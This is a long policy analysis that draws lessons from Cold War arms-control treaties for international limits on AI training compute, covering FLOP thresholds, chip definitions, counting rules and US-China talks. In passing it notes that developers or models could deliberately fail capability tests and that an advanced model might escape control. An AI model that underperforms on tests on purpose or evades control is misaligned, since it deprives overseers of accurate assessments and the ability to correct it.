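Before signing, the Soviet Union legally moved more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, where the treaty would not require it to destroy them. It also kept three army divisions in Europe but transferred them to the navy as coastal defence troops. Moscow then argued that the equipment of these divisions and of its naval infantry, about 3,700 pieces, did not count because the negotiations had excluded naval forces. The other signatories replied that the treaty counted such equipment on land whichever service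 owned it, apart from some listed exceptions.

The dispute held up ratification until June 1991, when the Soviet government agreed to equivalent cuts elsewhere in its forces. It also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the pieces of equipment it had moved east.

The move beyond the Urals involved more than ten times as much equipment as the naval transfer, but it did less damage to the treaty's purpose, which was to prevent a surprise attack in Europe. Tanks in Siberia could return only by a long rail journey that satellites could watch. The coastal divisions were still in Europe and could fight there as before.

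### Is a partial limit worth having?

The same test applies to New START, which was meant to limit the warheads that each country could deliver to the other's territory. Russia's short-range warheads are in storage and most could not reach the United States from Russia, so for Washington, leaving them out did little to weaken the limit. The omission matters much more to NATO's European members, because many of these weapons could hit them.

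There is little sign that Russia used the gap to build more short-range warheads. In 2020 US Strategic Command predicted significant growth, but in March 2026 the State Department found "no indications of a large-scale increase". Russia has instead developed new kinds of long-range weapon that the treaty did not cover, such as the Burevestnik and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. According to *World nuclear forces*, the Burevestnik is probably still several years from deployment.

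Supporters also hoped in 2010 that New START would lead to limits on short-range weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate them. DiNanno (2026) told senators in March that the supporters' argument "did not hold up well", and these failures support him on this point. They do not show that the United States would have done better without the treaty, since no administration had a way to make Russia negotiate over these weapons.

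A single ceiling on all warheads would cover both Russia's short-range weapons and America's reserve, and each government could choose its own mix. A ceiling of 3,700, the present American level, would require Russia to retire about 700 warheads and the United States none, so Moscow would have little reason to agree. Including China would be harder still. Lewis points out that verifying stockpile cuts would require inspections beyond anything China has accepted in any context.

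## Choosing what to limit in an AI agreement

Many people drafting proposals for AI agreements want to prevent superintelligence, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Unlike a warhead, which exists before a treaty limits it even if no inspector can find it, superintelligence has not been built yet. A treaty could ban it by name, but inspectors would still need a rule they could apply to a developer who was only part of the way to building it.

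### Why not limit capability directly?

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI says that a limit on capabilities would be ideal. But a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then the model may be impossible to contain. A finished model is software, which a state can copy and hide far more easily than a warhead. A developer can, however, estimate the FLOP in a training run before starting it.

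Researchers can also predict part of what extra compute will achieve. Scaling laws relate the FLOP used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, to how well the model predicts unseen text. Nobody can reliably infer from that score whether a model can design a pathogen or automate AI research. MIRI adds that the laws assume fixed algorithms and data, while developers keep improving both.

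The heads of two leading AI companies still prefer to limit capability. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the law could either cap the compute companies use to improve their models or forbid them to train and deploy models at set capability levels without matching safeguards. He favoured the second option and left regulators to set the levels, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a series of capability levels, with companies proving their safeguards before moving up a level. They suggested measuring progress by "perplexity", which scores how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Scaling laws already forecast this score, so a limit on perplexity would leave the same gap between the number and the danger as a limit on compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that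 laboratories calculate perplexity differently.

Amodei was writing about American law, under which outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A treaty with the same rule would require rival governments to test each other's unreleased models.

### Six things to count

Drafters have at least six substitutes for capability. The table gives a rough comparison by the four tests that applied to silos.

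| Item limited | Can the other side see it? | Can the parties define it? | Does it track dangerous capability? | Cheapest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Partly, from production and sales records | Yes, with a list of chip types | Loosely | Rent chips |
| Data-centre power | Yes, at large sites | Yes, in megawatts | Loosely | Install more efficient chips |
| Cluster speed (FLOP/s) | Roughly, at large sites | Only after agreeing which chips form one cluster | Moderately | Run a smaller cluster for longer |
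| Chip-hours | Only from records | Yes, for one type of chip | Moderately | Use faster chips |
| FLOP per training run | Only with access to chips or records | Only with detailed accounting rules | Better than the others | Use better algorithms |
| Share of compute spent on development | Only with auditors inside the company | With difficulty | Tracks the pace of progress, not the level | Buy more chips |

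A chip is the closest equivalent to a missile launcher. It is expensive, and only a handful of companies can make its essential parts. Chip ownership is a weak measure, though, because a developer can train a model on someone else's chips. For example, US export controls restricted the chips that Chinese companies could buy, but those companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. The Commerce Department moved to restrict this remote access on 16 November 2026 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

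*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of proposed AI agreements, puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. A power limit based on this figure would be easy to state, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads of that size, and a developer who replaces old chips with more efficient ones gets more compute from the same power.

Cluster speed measures how fast a group of chips could compute, much as throw-weight measured how much a missile could carry. Inspectors could calculate it even when the chips are idle, but it doesn't show whether the cluster is used to train a new model or serve customers with an old one. Chip-hours also account for how long the chips run. Cloud companies already charge by the chip-hour, so many of the records exist, but a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one.

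MIRI prefers to limit the FLOP in each training run, because that figure roughly tracks capability and cost, and outsiders could verify it by monitoring chips. It acknowledges that a smaller run with better data can produce a more capable model. Developers can also improve a model by using more compute after pre-training or while it answers questions, and researchers understand the effect of that compute less well.

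### Converting chips into FLOP

The units are linked by a simple formula:

FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × seconds × share of full speed achieved

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and MIRI's calculations imply the same speed. Sixteen of them running at full speed for a year would perform 16 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 31.5 million seconds, or about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the totals most common in proposals and laws.

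| H100s | Approximate power | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | 20 years | 198 years | 1,980 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |

Real training runs are slower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 35 per cent of full speed, every duration in the table would nearly triple. Ten thousand chips would then need a little over three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 331 days to reach 10²⁶.

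A limit on chips alone does not cap the total compute used in a training run, since a small cluster can cross any compute threshold if it runs long enough. However, a developer who spends three years on one run will probably finish with an outdated model, and monitors will have had three years to detect the run.

### Where the proposed bans fall

Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals that set numerical limits, including Scher and colleagues' draft. The other three, all from 2025, are *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

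| Proposal | Training banned above | Computing speed banned above | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | None | 10²² FLOP, or a cluster of 16 H100s (monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) (licence) |
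| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) (licence) |

Post-training is further training that adapts a model after its main run.

The highest proposed threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. START's negotiators could argue about numbers while agreeing on what one warhead would do to a city. Drafters of AI agreements have no comparable shared estimate of harm, so each threshold depends on how much risk its author will accept and what else the agreement restricts.

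MIRI chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so repeating either run would be illegal. MIRI doesn't consider today's models dangerous in the relevant sense, but it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It also expects an agreement to take a year or two to come into force, by which time better algorithms would allow developers to train more capable models with 10²⁴ FLOP.

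Even under so low a limit, people could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also leaves room to exempt uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. But a training run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars, so the ban on larger runs would affect many companies and universities as well as the few frontier laboratories.

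Aguirre and Miotti et al. would both ban training runs above 250 times DeepSeek-R1's training compute, but they would require a licence well below that level. Comparing only the bans therefore exaggerates the disagreement between the proposals. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be illegal under Scher's and Al Ramiah's proposals, and under the other two a regulator could refuse to license it.

The caps on speed also make the higher bans easier to enforce. A cluster at Miotti's maximum speed would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which would give an inspector plenty of time to intervene. A cluster at Aguirre's maximum would need 116 days.

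Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a low limit, which would cover more of the models that might prove dangerous but be much harder to verify. They would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, which could pass the 10²² monitoring threshold in about a week and the 10²³ post-training limit in 72 days. They admit that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters that small, and say only that a two-year run to 10²⁴ "might be detected". They recognised that higher limits would be easier to check, because 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000, but gave this little weight.

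### Thresholds already in law

Three existing laws use FLOP thresholds, and none of them bans a model for exceeding one.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Duties to publish safety information and report critical incidents, with further duties for large companies |
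| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Duties for large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents |

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available first filter, because regulators can measure it early and it correlates with capability and risk. They also call it an imperfect proxy that should not by itself determine what a developer must do. In their view, high training compute should prompt evaluations, and the results should decide which safeguards the model needs.

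The proposed bans use compute in the way Heim and Koessler warn against. Under the European law, the developer of a large but harmless model loses some time on paperwork, while a ban would stop the model from being built. MIRI argues that evaluations come too late for a model that could escape control. This is persuasive for superintelligence but much less so for the ordinary models that a 10²⁴ limit would also stop. Neither system would catch a dangerous model trained with little compute.

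### Limiting how companies divide their compute

A government could avoid choosing a number between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ by regulating what companies do with the chips they have. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes this for American companies. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make such pacing possible.

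As an example, the group suggests that each company spend at least 70 per cent of its compute on inference for outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research. For a company with 100,000 H100s, that would mean:

- 70,000 chips serving customers
- 25,000 chips on safety research
- 5,000 chips left for developing more capable models

Companies could keep earning revenue while their development slowed. The group also points out that the rule would apply equally to every company, so a government could not easily use it to punish one it disliked. Whether a company had broken the rule would be a matter of fact, which would make it harder to bribe officials to overlook a breach.

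The rule depends on classifying each use of compute correctly, and companies would have reasons to misclassify some uses. A company could serve its model to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, then take the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data. Auditors with the same access as senior employees would check that the work was what the company claimed.

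Safety research is harder to classify, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The group would make companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety allocation to improve capabilities would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent and raise it once the publication rules worked. Even then, it assumes that 25 per cent spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent spent on development.

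A percentage limit doesn't cap total development compute. The 5,000 development chips in the example could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 230 days at full speed. If the company grew to a million chips, its 5 per cent could perform 10²⁷ in the same time. The group proposes that the government track capabilities with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results, and adjust the percentages accordingly. This would again require measuring capability, which is difficult, and a company could train its models to do badly on the tests.

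AI Futures Project also acknowledges that a constant percentage slows progress most at lower capability levels, when the danger is smaller. It therefore offers an alternative under which companies could use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This delay would matter most if AI began to speed up its own development. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for a similar reason, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

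In the long term, the group would prefer to drop these proxies and limit the risk that independent assessors estimate. For example, each company might have to keep its estimated risk of causing an irreversible catastrophe below 1 per cent a month. Such a limit would come closest to the real concern, but no inspector could prove an assessor wrong, and companies would press assessors for low estimates.

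The allocation rules would be harder to apply between countries, because Washington and Beijing would have to agree on auditors and each would want more access than a domestic regulator needs. The group thinks that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time. Idle chips would create the same problem as stored warheads, since a state that left the agreement could put them all to work at once. The group's longer plan for an international deal includes a threat of mutual destruction of compute to discourage this.

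### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, and Beijing calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcements did not specify what counted as an incident.

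Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover ways of testing advanced models, human control and the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this understanding, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how it would work. In China's account of the meeting, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. None of these accounts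 mentions a limit on chips, computing power or training.

Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and his administration uses chips to compete with China. The most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Beijing threatened countermeasures against the November restrictions on remote access. An equal ceiling on chips would require Washington to accept parity in the hardware its export controls are meant to deny China. A ceiling on the size of training runs would fit the controls better, because the two countries could comply with unequal numbers of chips. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI.

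It is unclear how large a lead Washington would need before it accepted a slowdown. AI Futures Project puts the present US lead over China at roughly four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research institute, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she reports that nobody had a clear answer and argues that fear of losing a race now matters more than the measured gap.

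Prominent Chinese advisers rejected the American executives' calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development came first and that restrictions should apply to systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Compulsory reports would build on the incident channel the governments have already agreed to create. Gao's rule, however, would limit capability directly and require the capability tests that compute limits are meant to avoid. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs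 are the main unfinished business.

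## Defining a chip and a training run

The 1972 ban on converting silos was weak because it never defined a heavy missile. A compute limit also needs to define which chips count and which computation belongs to a training run. The United States has been defining powerful chips since October 2022, when it restricted their export to China. Nvidia has since designed several chips to fall just outside those definitions.

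### Chips built to fit the rule

The Commerce Department's 2022 rule applied only to chips that met two thresholds. The first was a speed score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 989 × 16, or 15,824. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Training a large model involves thousands of chips that constantly share results, so slow links make a cluster less useful.

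Nvidia kept the processors as fast as before and slowed the links.

| Chip | Speed score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to sell | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Free to sell | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

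The slower links did not stop Chinese companies from training strong models. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 describes training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

In October 2023 the department dropped the link test and restricted every data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more. Buyers could still have combined many smaller chips, so the department added a test of performance density, which is the speed score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The rule covered chips scoring 2,400 or more if their density was 1.6 or more, and chips scoring 1,600 or more if their density was 3.2 or more. Nvidia responded with three new chips.

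| Chip | Speed score | Density | Line it narrowly avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.3 | Score of 1,600 |

The H20 used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but had only 15 per cent of its speed. The unused area helped it comply, because a chip with the same speed but smaller than 740 square millimetres would have had a density above 3.2. The H20 also had more and faster memory than the H100. Memory often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was good for inference despite being poor for training, and the speed score did not capture this difference.

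Washington changed its policy several times. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, citing the chip's memory and link speeds, and in July it said it would grant licences. A rule of January 2026 let officials approve sales to China case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualified, with a score of 15,824 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes a second. Its score was nearly seven times the H20's, and in late 2026 licensed sales still included no chip with a higher score. The November restrictions on remote access applied to rented chips, which a rule on exports does not cover.

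Nvidia's redesigned chips complied with the rule, as the SS-19 had complied with the Interim Agreement. The United States could rewrite its rule unilaterally after a year, but under a treaty, the state that had bought the redesigned chips would have to agree to the new definition. The Soviet Union accepted a definition of "heavy" only when that definition allowed the SS-19s already in its silos.

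Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Seven H20s have a higher combined speed score than one H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) points out that the export controls assume someone can stop buyers from doing this but provide no way to do so.

### What counts as one cluster

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI counts the chips in a cluster together. It uses the same speed score as the US rule and requires monitoring of any cluster with more total speed or memory than 16 H100s. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts only speed.

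The H20 shows how much this difference matters.

- Speed only: 253,184 ÷ 2,368 = 106 H20s without monitoring
- Speed or memory: 1,280 gigabytes ÷ 96 = 13 H20s without monitoring

MIRI added memory to make it harder to spread an illegal training run across several small clusters.

The draft also defines when separate machines form one cluster. Chips belong together if they are in the same place, if links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same task. The first two tests are easier to check. The third stops an owner from linking distant machines at 24 gigabits a second and calling them separate, but to apply it, inspectors would have to know what the machines were doing.

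Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, because an owner could claim that a chip was broken and later use it. START treated empty silos in much the same way for a similar reason.

### What goes into the total

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates include only the final pre-training run. Three sets of rules include more than that. The first is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The second is California's SB 53, whose definition is given in the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency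 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The third is in the MIRI draft.

| Compute used for | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the original developer | Added to pre-training | Added to pre-training | Separate limit of 10²³ FLOP |
| Changes by another company | The company takes on duties above one-third of the original compute | Added to the original run | Separate limit of 10²³ FLOP |
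| Generating private training data | Added, including data later rejected | Not mentioned in the definition | Outside the definition of a training run |
| Training a larger model used as a teacher | Left out | Not mentioned in the definition | Subject to the limits only if the teacher is new |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Every operation counts as one | Integer and floating-point operations count | The higher of two counts |

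Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers. A developer could stop a run just below a threshold, call the result a finished model and continue training it as a new one. The EU guidelines prevent this by treating all the original developer's work after the large pre-training run begins as work on the same model.

The European Commission's guidelines are more lenient toward companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The reasoning is that changing a large model takes more arithmetic than making the same change to a small one. But the effect of fine-tuning does not depend only on how much compute it uses. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's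 Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which institutions materially changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute.

According to the notes to MIRI's draft, the limit on post-training is meant for models trained before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 such models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. However, the definition of post-training covers any training after pre-training, including on new models. It also does not specify whether successive runs are counted together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each be below the limit but total 9 × 10²³. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, because every run above 10²² FLOP needs their consent.

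Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. Generating this text is inference, so a rule that counts only training compute leaves it out. The EU guidelines count this compute if the data is private. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used for all 100.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected to this kind of rule because little of the generated data may reach the final training mix. The objection is weak where the developer generated many samples to choose the best, because the selection improves the model. It is stronger for data that taught the model nothing, and the guidelines exclude failed experiments. This leaves a developer some room to describe rejected samples as a failed experiment. The guidelines also exempt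 publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student can gain abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch. The EU guidelines don't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, but they do count the compute used to generate private data for the student. The teacher may be regulated as a separate model, but the AI Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market.

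Counting the teacher's full compute toward each student's total would close the gap, but twenty students would then have the same large total, however little each had learned. California's legislature acknowledged in *California SB 53* (2025) that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. MIRI's draft would limit training runs above 10²² FLOP to approved techniques, and the approving body could choose not to approve distillation.

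**Low-precision arithmetic.** Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If a rule counted an 8-bit operation as half an operation, a developer could do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones under the same limit. The EU guidelines therefore count every operation equally. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, recommends the same.

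Counting all operations equally leaves the opposite gap, because a developer could do fewer operations with longer numbers. MIRI's draft counts both the actual operations and their 16-bit equivalent, and uses whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to bit length, a run of 6 × 10²³ operations on 32-bit numbers counts as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and would be illegal. The same number of 8-bit operations counts as 6 × 10²³ and would be allowed.

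The Frontier Model Forum would leave out discarded versions of a model when counting training compute, but MIRI's definition of a training run includes large searches that train many versions to find the best settings. Discarded versions add nothing directly to the final model, but the search may be the reason it performs well. Both the Forum and the EU guidelines exclude calculations that a developer repeats to save memory, so an inspector who measured only chip activity would have to subtract them.

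### One model on both sides of the line

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data. It also distils from a teacher model that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The table compares the total under different counting rules with the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Counting rule | Total (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
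| Pre-training only, as in most published estimates | 8 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| SB 53's definition | 9 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| EU guidelines | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| EU guidelines plus the teacher | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | Above |

If the company published its synthetic data, the EU total would fall to 9 × 10²⁴, although the model would be exactly the same.

The rules also give different results for the same run under their own thresholds. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If another company fine-tuned it with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, MIRI's draft would forbid the run as too large. Under the EU guidelines, the company would take on no new duties, because it would have used one-fifteenth of the original compute and the threshold is one-third. California's SB 53 would count the original training and the fine-tuning together, for a total of 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 3 per cent of its threshold.

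### Estimating the same run three ways

Even with an agreed list of what to include, developers can estimate total compute in different ways. The EU guidelines allow them to calculate it from the model's design or from the chips. The design method multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of training tokens (pieces of text) and by six. The chip method uses the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, and the Commission's examples assume the chips run at half their top speed.

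DeepSeek reported that V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, used 37 billion parameters for each token and took about 2.8 million chip-hours.

| Method | Estimate for DeepSeek-V3 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Design: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips: half of top speed with 16-bit numbers | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips: half of top speed with 8-bit numbers | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |

The design estimate is the most reliable because it doesn't require guessing how busy the chips were. An outsider with only the chip records could reach a figure three times as high, just short of the EU threshold. The design method can also mislead, because V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Counting all of them would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is why the Commission recommends the formula only for certain models that use all their parameters for every token.

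The Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer who honestly reported 9 × 10²⁴ could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10²⁵ and crossed the threshold. That error is tolerable for a rule that triggers paperwork and tests, but a ban would need either a narrower margin or a threshold low enough to allow for the error.

### A type rule for chips and models

SALT II counted every missile of a type as having a capability if one of them had shown it in a flight test. A similar rule for chips would rate each chip at the highest performance that any chip made from the same silicon could reach. It would have counted the H800 as an H100 from the start. The 2022 export rule partly did this by also covering chips that could be programmed to reach the restricted link speed.

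Under such a rule, a data centre with 1,000 H20s would count as having 1,000 H100s, although its chips have the combined speed of about 150. The rule would remove the incentive to sell slowed-down versions of powerful chips, but it would also penalise a country that wanted weaker chips for harmless uses. For bombers, SALT II accepted physical differences that showed an aircraft could not perform a mission. A chipmaker could similarly leave the extra processing units off the silicon instead of disabling them.

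For AI models, the type could be a family, meaning a pre-trained model and everything developers make from it by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. If one member showed a dangerous capability in a test, every member would count as having it. Similarly, the EU guidelines treat all the original developer's later versions as one model, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers report only the best version from each family every six months. Reporting only the best version saves a great deal of testing, but the developer may decide which version is best, and a more dangerous version, such as one trained specifically on virology, might score worse overall.

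A family rule for AI models would depend on tests that the other side cannot see. Missile flights are visible from abroad, but a company tests its models on its own computers and could skip the test that would raise the whole family's count.

START I addressed a milder version of this problem by counting most new missiles as carrying at least a minimum number of warheads, based on their throw-weight. Similarly, EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has the capabilities of the most advanced models, whether or not anyone has tested it. The developer can try to prove otherwise, which START did not allow for a missile. But under the Commission's guidelines, the developer cannot use the model's safeguards as evidence, because the classification depends on what the model could do without them, much as SALT II counted an SS-19 with one warhead as MIRVed.

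The presumption could also be unfair to developers who make a model safer. A company that removed a dangerous ability from one version would get no credit if the whole family still counted as dangerous, so it would have less reason to try. The strict rule is easier to defend for models that anyone can download, because an outsider might be able to restore the ability easily.

The hardest thing to determine would be which models belong to the same family. Fine-tuned and merged models contain their parent's parameters, so an inspector with access to both could compare them. A distilled model learns from its teacher's outputs instead of inheriting its parameters, and those outputs may have reached it through public text that its developer didn't know another model had written.

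## Keeping a compute limit tied to dangerous capability

Suppose two governments agreed on every definition and banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. A few years later, a developer with better algorithms and data could build a far more capable model within the same limit. Inspectors could still count FLOP correctly, but the limit would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. How soon this would happen depends on how closely compute tracks capability, which researchers dispute.

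### Does training compute track capability?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (May 2024), Heim and Koessler start their case for compute from the scaling laws, which link more training compute to better text prediction. Better prediction usually goes with better performance on useful tasks, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Each link is imperfect, but Heim and Koessler think compute is harder to manipulate than the alternatives. A developer can make a model fail a test on purpose, but cutting the compute without changing the methods produces a weaker model.

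Two months later, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, by the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024), argued that existing thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. She cited a public ranking of downloadable models, where the best scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters had risen from an average of about 39 to about 77 per cent in two years. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion.

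These comparisons show that methods improved, but they are weaker evidence about compute, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. By the formula in the EU guidelines, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a 180-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens takes slightly less, 6.5 × 10²³.

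Hooker's point about forecasting is harder to answer, because nobody could predict which capabilities would appear at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and no government had justified its choice of number. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By the time Hooker wrote, one such model had exceeded that threshold about sixfold without any obvious new danger. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

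Later evidence supports parts of both arguments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 results from 38 benchmark tests. Its method assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and that the score is 50 per cent when the two are equal. GPT-4, from March 2023, comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The method used no data on compute, yet each tenfold increase in training compute went with a roughly similar gain in capability. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each built to one recipe at several sizes, ten times the compute added about 0.3 to 0.5 units.

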